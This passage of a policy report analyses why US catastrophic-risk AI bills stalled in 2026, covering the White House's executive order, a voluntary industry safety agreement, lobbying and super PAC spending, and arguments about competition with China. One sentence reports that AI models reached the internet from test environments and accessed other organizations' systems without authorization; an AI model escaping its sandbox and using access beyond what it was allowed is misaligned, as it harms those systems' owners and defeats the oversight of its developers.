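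Two other recommendations conflicted with most of the bills. The White House wanted no "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and wanted to stop states from regulating AI development at all. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce with power to write rules, and Warner's bill would create a safety board. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might have met the first condition because it relies on the existing Energy Department, but its fines of at least $1 million a day are hard to call minimally burdensome.

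Together, the two conditions made a bargain over state laws very difficult, because Democrats would have had to give up state rules on AI development without getting a new federal regulator in return.

### The executive order of June 2026

In the spring of 2026 Trump came close to adopting a firmer policy on frontier models. He was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures had reportedly called him before he postponed it. Trump worried that the policy could weaken America's lead in AI (Associated Press in Fortune, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

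Twelve days later he signed a narrower version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

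Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* described the order as a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. The change was real but limited. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. That clause limits what agencies can do under the order. Congress could still have passed a licensing law, but members could easily see Trump's view of the idea.

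The episode also showed how quickly Trump's position could change. A majority leader deciding whether to give an AI bill a week of floor time had to rely on the support of a president who had just postponed his own order.

### The "hoax" post

In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Trump responded on September 14 in a post, quoted by Solender, that called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Roll Call).

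Federal law does punish hacking, and the June order told the attorney general to prioritize cases involving AI. But prosecution comes after the harm, which makes it a poor way to deal with a catastrophe. It also works badly when no one told the model to break in, because computer crime laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization.

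Thom Tillis, a Republican who was retiring from the Senate, rejected Trump's use of the word "hoax". But he still thought that regulation should start with the industry working out how to police itself, and that Congress could then write some of the results into law.

### The voluntary agreement

Fifteen days after the post, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

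1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system.

Trump called the White House's safety agreement with major AI developers "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. But the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Joe Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump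 replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call).

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). The name comes from his decision that federal agencies should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

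The task force adopted its charter on October 15. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They didn't discuss any new laws or rules, but the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. One of the leaders, the defense official Emil Michael, took on building a reporting system.

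The original agreement had no deadlines. The White House published some on December 3, though every commitment remains voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee.

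The program overlaps with the July FRONTIER Act in several places but has much less force:

| Question | Voluntary program | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Nobody; six companies have signed | Every developer above the bill's thresholds |
| What do outside auditors do? | Assess the company's own controls, with no date for finishing | Check large developers every year; licensed verifiers also judge whether the largest developers' risk management is adequate |
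| Who hears about incidents? | The task force, through a system still in development | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours |
| Can the government stop a dangerous model? | Gives it no new power | Yes, by emergency order |
| What happens to a company that breaks its word? | No stated penalty | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and more for defying an emergency order |

The program's one clear advantage is speed. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026, large developers would have had until September 2027 to publish their safety frameworks. The six companies promised to have auditors in place within about three months of signing. But a company could meet the three-month deadline just by hiring an auditor, before anyone had examined a model.

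Trump's tone softened somewhat in November. Early that month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant voluntary or very light guardrails. A Republican leader could not have told from either remark which of the pending bills, if any, Trump would sign.

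### Did the prospect of a veto stop the bills?

Republican leaders had good reason to worry about a veto. Even with the support of every Democrat and independent in the Senate, a bill would need 13 Republican votes to end a filibuster and 20 to override a veto.

The gap between passing a bill and overriding a veto is far larger in the House than in the Senate. If every House member in spring 2026 had voted, the 214 Democrats would have needed three votes from outside their party to pass a bill and 75 to override a veto.

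A vote on a bill that Trump opposed would also have forced Republican members to choose between him and a popular cause shortly before an election. Leaders can spare members that choice by not scheduling a vote.

White House opposition also fits the timing better than most explanations. The administration had favored light regulation since its first days in office, and Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" standard ten weeks after the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was introduced. Anyone who weighed the bill's chances in 2026 could expect the White House to resist it.

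There is little direct evidence that congressional leaders considered the possibility of a veto. Trump did not threaten to veto a particular bill in any of the statements described above. That is only weak evidence that leaders weren't concerned about a veto, because the White House normally makes formal veto threats when a bill is about to reach the floor, and none of these bills got that far. Leaders also rarely admit to dropping a bill because they fear the president.

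Thune's behavior is the best evidence that a veto did not seem certain. The day after the "hoax" post he was still working on his bill with Klobuchar, and by September 23 he thought Trump was willing to listen. The bill's reported terms went well beyond the March framework, and Thune would hardly have spent weeks negotiating them if he had been sure Trump would reject the result. But a leader gives up much less by negotiating than by committing floor time, so the prospect of a veto might still have stopped him later.

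In the House, the president's influence is hard to separate from the Speaker's own views. Mike Johnson told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. Trump's post came a day later, so it did not create Johnson's opposition. The two men then summoned the AI executives to the White House together. Johnson probably needed no veto threat to keep the FRONTIER Act off the floor, but that would have been much harder if Trump had wanted the bill.

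### Did voluntary action replace a law?

Executive action can weaken the case for a law even without a veto threat. A member of Congress who hears that companies are already hiring auditors may decide that a bill requiring audits can wait. Duball called the September agreement a stopgap for federal legislation.

Some members did respond to the White House's measures in this way. Johnson promised only further deliberation on the day of the agreement. Months earlier, at a hearing described in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a member welcomed the June order, said the president was "right to act", and promised to watch how the federal cybersecurity agency carried it out, which is easier than writing a law. But that subcommittee had no authority over the FRONTIER Act or the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so this did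 not delay either bill.

The dates suggest that the bills did not stall mainly because the June order and the companies' commitments substituted for legislation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been pending for eight months when Trump signed the order and for exactly a year when the companies signed their commitments. Johnson was saying that companies "can self-police" two weeks before they promised him anything, so the agreement gave him a further argument for a position he already held.

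The agreement also did not end the effort to pass a law. The Senate talks apparently resumed in October, and three new proposals had appeared by early December. This activity should have declined if many members had thought the companies' promises were enough.

In response to the case for informal measures, Hawley said in September that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted to "firm it up so we know that it's going to be done going forward". He and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". On the day of the White House agreement, Hawley published an op-ed in The Washington Post calling for mandatory testing before release.

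Trump's record supports Hawley's point about permanence. Trump revoked Biden's AI policy in his first week back in office, and noted this with pride in his December 2025 order. The next president could revoke the June order just as quickly. The September agreement is even easier to undo, since a company could abandon it without any president acting. Amazon is not among the six companies that signed it, although Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch.

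Informal arrangements adapt more easily than laws. AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so a law that fixed those methods in detail would soon be out of date. But this is a weak objection to Hawley's bill, which would require companies to take part in testing and leave most of the technical detail to the Energy Department.

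Voluntary commitments could make a law easier to pass later. The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward self-regulation, though he thought it left important questions open. Once six companies are paying for audits, a law requiring audits would cost them little extra and would also bind rivals that had made no commitments.

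The task force's 120 days run until February 12, 2027, almost six weeks after the bills of the 119th Congress expire. A Republican leader who wanted to hear the administration's conclusions before acting therefore had to wait for the next Congress. The voluntary program probably did most to delay a law by giving undecided members a respectable reason to wait during the lame-duck session.

### The limits of presidential influence

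Trump did not always get what he wanted from Congress on AI. In 2025 Congress twice declined to override state AI laws, the second time less than three weeks after he publicly asked it to. He asked again in the March 2026 framework, and as of December 6 Congress had not overridden them.

But blocking a president's request takes far fewer votes than passing a law he opposes. Senate Democrats and independents could have filibustered the defense bill's override of state AI laws without any Republican help, and they needed only four Republicans to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Overriding a veto would have required 20 Senate Republicans.

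The defeats therefore show that Trump could not make Congress pass an AI law, but they are little evidence of whether Congress could have passed one over his objections. They do show that some Republicans were willing to defy him on AI. Hawley and Blackburn fought the moratorium and later sponsored the testing bill, but overriding a veto would have required 18 more Republican senators.

Trump's support would have given Johnson a strong reason to allow a vote on a bill and made backing it less risky for Republican senators. But Trump would probably have asked for the terms of his March framework in return, and those terms would have made it hard to win the seven or more Democratic or independent votes a bill still needed in the Senate.

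## What did industry lobbying achieve?

AI companies and their investors spent record sums to influence Washington in 2025 and 2026, but Congress did not pass the override of state laws that most of them wanted. Their lobbying may have helped delay the catastrophic-risk bills, but there is little direct evidence that it changed any legislator's position on them.

### Spending on lobbyists

Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending every quarter. These are the totals for six companies, in millions of dollars:

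| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The 2025 figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026), and those for Meta and Nvidia from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Raw Story reported the Alphabet and Microsoft figures from an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against big money in politics. Bloomberg's counts are lower, at $13.1 million for Alphabet and $9.4 million for Microsoft. The 2026 figures come from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) and its review of the following quarter (Issue One, 2026).

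Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry. In the first half of 2026, Meta and Alphabet accounted for more than 60 percent of the six companies' lobbying spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic for about 16 percent. But the two AI laboratories were catching up. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent more than twice as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI nearly twice as much, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

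Lobbying spending kept rising over the summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. Meta remained the biggest spender among the large technology companies, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

It is impossible to tell how much of this money went toward catastrophic-risk bills, because lobbying reports list subjects and often bill numbers but don't divide the spending between them. Companies also need not disclose whether they supported or opposed a bill. OpenAI and Anthropic reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense purchasing. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that Google lobbied on at least a dozen bills on AI and children's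 online safety in late 2025. Much of Nvidia's spending probably concerned chip exports.

Spending is also a poor guide to influence. NetChoice, the trade group that attacked the audits in the draft Great American AI Act, spent only $60,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Some of the most effective contacts may never appear in a filing, such as the calls that technology figures reportedly made to Trump before he postponed his executive order in May 2026.

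### Spending on elections

The industry also put money into super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups trying to shape AI policy, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

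A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm $40 million, according to Gage. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, but Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees gave to the network's super PACs.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) gives their spending on federal candidates from election filings through November 11:

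| Network | Arm for Democrats | Arm for Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Think Big, $19.7 million | American Mission, $16.3 million | $36.0 million |
| Public First | Jobs and Democracy, $18.9 million | Defending Our Values, $7.9 million | $26.8 million |

Meta's own super PACs concentrated on state elections, which these totals exclude. Obsolete reported that Meta had also given tens of millions of dollars to American Edge, a group that bought advertisements supporting the 2025 moratorium on state laws.

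Several smaller groups also supported regulation. Some, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked candidates they saw as too friendly to the industry. Gage counts $44.4 million in spending by all supporters of regulation and $27.9 million by the industry's side. Her industry figure seems to omit the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent attacking one candidate. Even with that added, supporters of regulation outspent the industry's side on federal candidates by about $8 million.

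Meta and Alphabet together spent more on lobbying than the other four companies combined. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". His claim was wrong about campaign money but closer to the truth about lobbying.

### What the companies asked for

The companies did not all want the same thing. Obsolete compiled what they and their allies asked for in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan:

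| Who | Request |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state laws and create a "purely voluntary" national framework |
| Meta | Override state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda |
| Google | Override state laws and create a national framework for frontier models, focused on national security |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Override state restrictions on developing models |
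| TechNet, a trade association | Suspend state laws on developing frontier models until national standards exist |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Neither mentioned an override |

Even this list makes the industry's positions look more consistent than they were. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, although Amodei publicly called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". Microsoft's comments did not include an override, but a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta later pushed for the moratorium. One industry lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea had come from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the bigger companies also wanted it but worried about looking greedy.

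OpenAI changed its position more than once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023, but in 2025 the company wanted any national framework to be voluntary. By September 2026 it was pressing for quick federal legislation. It was also the company most supportive of the Senate talks between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were more skeptical, fearing the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

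OpenAI may have become more worried about the risks. But the senators' draft also contained the override of state laws that the company had wanted since 2025, so supporting it required little sacrifice. Timing may have mattered too. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that by early October, industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. A bill written while Republicans held both chambers would probably have been easier on the industry than one written in 2027.

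Most of these requests concerned principles rather than particular bills, but they suggest how the companies would have judged the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It makes testing compulsory and leaves every state law in place, so a company that wanted a voluntary framework and an override of state laws would get neither. The companies' view of the FRONTIER Act is harder to infer, because that bill offered an override on frontier AI in return for audits and fines. NetChoice's complaint that the June draft could expose trade secrets is the clearest objection from a trade association to one of the main proposals.

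### How lobbying can delay a bill without defeating it

The bills would expire if Congress did not pass them by January 3, 2027, so companies opposed to them did not need a majority to vote them down.

Companies can stall a bill by commenting on drafts. Sponsors show them the text because a bill the industry can accept is more likely to attract Republicans. But each round of comments takes time and leads to changes that someone else dislikes. Companies commented on the Senate draft in September, and the senators apparently never introduced it.

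But others besides companies also commented. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their override of state laws between June and July after hearing from interested groups, which went against what most of the industry wanted.

A company can also support a federal law in general while objecting to every actual bill. Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose AI safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024, accused companies of telling states to leave a subject to Congress and then making it impossible for Congress to act. He cited data privacy, on which California passed a law in 2018 and Congress still had not passed one six years later.

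Wiener was not neutral, since the industry had fought his own bill, but NetChoice's behavior fits his description. OpenAI's support for the Senate talks doesn't fit it. Anthropic's behavior fits only partly, because its objections reportedly helped put the Senate bill on hold in October, but one of them was that the bill required too little disclosure.

The companies' disagreements could delay a bill even if no company intended it. A senator who wanted the whole industry's support would have had to satisfy OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors behind Leading the Future, and a clause that pleased one could easily lose another's support.

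The third way is to threaten members with campaign spending. The cryptocurrency industry provided the model in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars. Sledge describes the method as building a huge fund, then using it to punish candidates who favor regulation the donors oppose and to reward friends in both parties. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the AI super PACs backed by OpenAI figures and Andreessen Horowitz as using much the same method against lawmakers who pushed state AI rules.

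If a super PAC's threat to attack members of Congress works, they avoid the subject and the super PAC never has to attack them, so a successful threat leaves little trace in spending records. The dates are consistent with such a threat having worked, because the super PAC Leading the Future started a month before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. Those two senators were unusually hard to threaten because neither faced reelection in 2026.

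### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future made a major example of only one candidate, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's RAISE Act. The network spent $8.2 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

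A member of Congress could have read this result in different ways. Opponents spent $8.2 million attacking Bores because he had written an AI safety law, and he lost even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much. But the winner also wanted AI regulation.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act a month later, so the attack on Bores did not deter them. It may have deterred other members, but those who decide against sponsoring a bill rarely say so publicly.

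According to the filings, the network spent $8.2 million against Bores, which was practically all of its spending against federal candidates. It therefore spent little or nothing attacking the sponsors of the catastrophic-risk bills or any other sitting member of Congress.

It spent far more on helping candidates. Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres of New York and $599,000 supporting Jimmy Panetta of California, both Democrats in safe House seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on safe seats does little to change who controls Congress, but it can protect a member in a primary or earn the member's goodwill.

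Some of the ads had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". The network also supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, whom another ad called a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who won with this help might feel grateful to the network, but the voters had not endorsed its views on regulation.

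### Did the industry lose the election?

Most analysts thought the AI industry's spending on the midterms had largely failed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn their money into victories. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that industry groups had done poorly while safety groups "won big". Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The network's candidates also lost two House races, in Montana and North Carolina (Gage). Altman had said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

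On the other side, every candidate whom Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election lost, according to Gage. Tomorrow Together had six targets and Guardrails Alliance five, with one person on both lists, so ten candidates lost in all. But most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. Public First's results were similar, in that the Democrats it backed won and most of its Republicans lost.

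The industry's result looks less bad when compared with those of other spenders. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that 44 percent of all outside money in decided general-election races backed the winner, compared with 69 percent for the industry's side of the AI fight and 77 percent for Public First's side. Leading the Future beat the average mainly by choosing safe seats, and Public First's figure is based on only $1.1 million of spending. SLF PAC, the biggest spender on the list, spent just 3 percent of its money on the winning side. The AI groups' results therefore depended heavily on which party and seats they chose.

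Polls are equally mixed on whether voters cared. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that less than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centers as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll that let people answer freely. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The difference in questions explains much of the gap, because many people will agree that an issue matters when a pollster raises it, even if they would never have mentioned it themselves.

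None of this shows how frightened members were before the election. When they had to decide whether to support a bill, in 2025 or the summer of 2026, Leading the Future still looked like a well-funded newcomer copying a successful model. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's groups less in the future. He assumes that they were afraid before, which is plausible, but he doesn't name anyone who was.

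If fear of the super PACs had been the main obstacle, the bills should have started to move after November 3. Trahan's revised bill and the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which had a Republican sponsor, appeared 16 days later. But work on both must have started well before the election, and the Democratic victory gave their sponsors other reasons to be bolder. Neither proposal had a markup by December 6.

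### What the industry's defeats reveal

The industry's worst defeat came in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state laws. Eight large technology companies had spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year, as Minkin (2025) calculated for Issue One. The vote is weaker evidence against the power of lobbying than it seems, because the industry needed Congress to pass the moratorium, whereas it could stop a catastrophic-risk bill if just a few members in the right positions did nothing.

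In 2024, the industry supported a mild bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, but that support was not enough to get it past Senator Ted Cruz. The FRONTIER Act could therefore have stalled even if every company had dropped its objections in 2026.

Critics of the industry often treat results that companies liked as proof that the companies caused them. Issue One wrote that the industry's lobbying in 2025 had "paid off", and its researcher Beckel said that Trump's December order against state laws was "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". But Trump had favored light regulation since his first days back in office, so the companies may not have needed to persuade him. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that super PAC money can determine which bills a newly elected member supports. It counts more than $180 million in gifts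 from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, though that total includes Anthropic's money, which went to a network that wanted more regulation.

### What would show that lobbying changed a vote?

Better evidence would have to connect the pressure to a particular decision. It could take several forms:

- A member withdraws support for a bill soon after hearing from a company or super PAC, with no other obvious reason.
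- A company asks for weaker wording in a draft, and the wording appears in the next version.
- Members who received the industry's money become less likely to support these bills than similar members who did not.
- Staff, lobbyists or internal documents describe a decision that a member made out of fear or as a favor.

The reporting on these bills names no member who withdrew support under pressure from the industry. Only some of the changes in definitions between the June draft and the July FRONTIER Act would have helped developers, and nobody has shown who asked for any of the changes. The Senate draft might reveal more about the industry's influence, but the senators never published it.

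The usual statistical test of industry influence compares members' votes with the money they received, but there were no votes on these bills. Sponsorship is a poor substitute because the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act had nine sponsors on record between them, too few to separate the effect of money from that of party or personal conviction.

The Punchbowl report on Anthropic and the Senate talks comes closest to the last kind of evidence because it connects a company's objections to a decision to hold a bill back, but its sources are unnamed.

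Lobbying probably had more effect on undecided members than on those who controlled the agenda. Cruz was blocking AI bills in 2024, before either super PAC network existed, and did not need a campaign donation to persuade him. But a House Republican with no strong views on AI could attract a well-funded opponent by sponsoring a safety bill, and there was no risk in staying out.

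## Did the argument about competition with China hold the bills back?

Members who stayed out of the debate could also say that a safety law would help China. Republican leaders made this argument before and after the bills appeared, but most of the bills' terms would take developers little time. Bills to restrict chip exports to China got much further, which suggests that many members cared about the American lead even when protecting it cost an American company money.

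### The argument and its premises

Ted Cruz was making this argument about China more than four months before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. On May 8, 2025, he held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*). Before the hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Fox Business, *Top AI CEOs to testify at Senate hearing convened by Cruz*). The witnesses were four technology executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power.

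The full argument has four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage. Cruz said after the hearing that the winner would "dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.
2. Safety rules slow developers down. At the hearing Cruz called standards a "code word for regulation", as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Tech Policy Press).
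3. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter. Altman told Cruz that the United States was ahead but that China was not far behind.
4. China would not slow down too. In September 2026 Mike Johnson said that with a moratorium on AI development "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call).

If all four are true, an American safety law could make a catastrophe more likely. The most powerful models would come from China, where American inspectors could not test them, and the United States would have only weaker systems to defend itself with.

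Others used the argument mainly against state laws. Trump wrote in November 2025 that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us", according to FeedBagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed a moratorium on state laws, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that European and state rules together would make it harder to stay ahead of China. Neither point counts against a federal safety law that replaces state rules.

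House leaders even used competition with China as a reason to legislate. In March 2026, Speaker Johnson, Brett Guthrie, Brian Babin and two others said that "Congress must take action" to beat China (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). They were endorsing the White House framework, which would override state laws and add few duties for developers. Four days later, Johnson promised to "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026).

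Democrats also talked about the race with China. Maria Cantwell pressed for faster adoption of American AI around the world at Cruz's hearing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. Roll Call reported that she called for strong federal standards and independent testing in September 2026, so she evidently thought these were compatible with faster adoption.

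### How large is the lead?

The public evidence on the size of the lead is mostly opinion from people with a stake in the answer. Obsolete wrote in June 2025 that the gap had reportedly shrunk from years to months. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world within five years, mainly because China lacked computing power. Another Chinese scientist thought the gap might be widening.

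American executives who want light rules have a reason to call the race close, and Chinese scientists who want more chips have a reason to say they are behind. The estimates also measure different things. A Chinese model could be only months behind the best American one while China had far fewer chips to train the next one.

Brad Smith told Cruz's hearing that the race would depend most on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If he is right, a short delay at the frontier matters less, and independent testing might help American companies sell to cautious foreign customers.

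### What would the bills cost in time and money?

The argument about competition with China depends on how much these bills would slow developers down. There seems to be no public estimate of this for any of the bills, but their terms give enough detail to make a rough one.

If the American lead is six months, the 45 days of early access in Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would equal a quarter of it. But the developer could train its next model during that time, so the delays would not add up from one model to the next. Some of the 45 days would probably also overlap with the company's own tests. Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access, so the White House evidently did not think a wait of about that length would lose the race with China.

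The FRONTIER Act would not make developers wait for permission. Its yearly outside audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. Even at a hypothetical $10 million each, three audits would cost 3 percent of that $1 billion. An emergency order could stop a model for months, but only if the government found an imminent catastrophic risk, and few people would want to use such a model to get ahead of China.

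The argument is stronger against the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. An understaffed testing program could keep companies waiting, and any copy of a model's weights given to the Energy Department would be another copy a foreign government could steal.

Still, safety rules can protect the lead as well as reduce it. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up at once, without doing the research. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report such thefts, and the audits could reveal whether a company was keeping its security promises.

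Critics of the argument also point to China's own rules. Obsolete notes that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States does, yet caught up quickly. It cites Chinese chatbots switching off image recognition during the national college entrance exams in June 2025. China's progress shows that a country can regulate AI and still advance fast, but a rule against cheating in exams puts very little burden on developers, so it is weak evidence about how burdensome testing for weapons or loss of control would be. China might also have caught up even faster without its rules.

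Some of the Senate's harshest critics of China did not accept that safety rules would make the US lose the race. Hawley wrote the testing bill, which lists foreign adversaries weaponizing AI as one of the dangers. Jim Banks of Indiana, who led the effort to restrict chip exports, joined Adam Schiff's bill on sharing information about security threats. So a senator could take the competition as seriously as Cruz did and still support a safety bill.

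### Chip exports as a test

Training advanced AI models takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most of them, and China cannot make enough of its own. Restricting chip exports protects the American lead but reduces these companies' sales, so politicians' positions on the restrictions help distinguish those who care about the lead from those who mention China mainly to spare companies from rules.

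The test is imperfect because there is a serious case for selling the chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that Chinese AI running on American chips gives the United States leverage, while a ban encourages China to build its own chips. After banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, the administration acted on this view by reversing the ban a few months later and, in December, allowing sales of the far more powerful H200. The government was to receive 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

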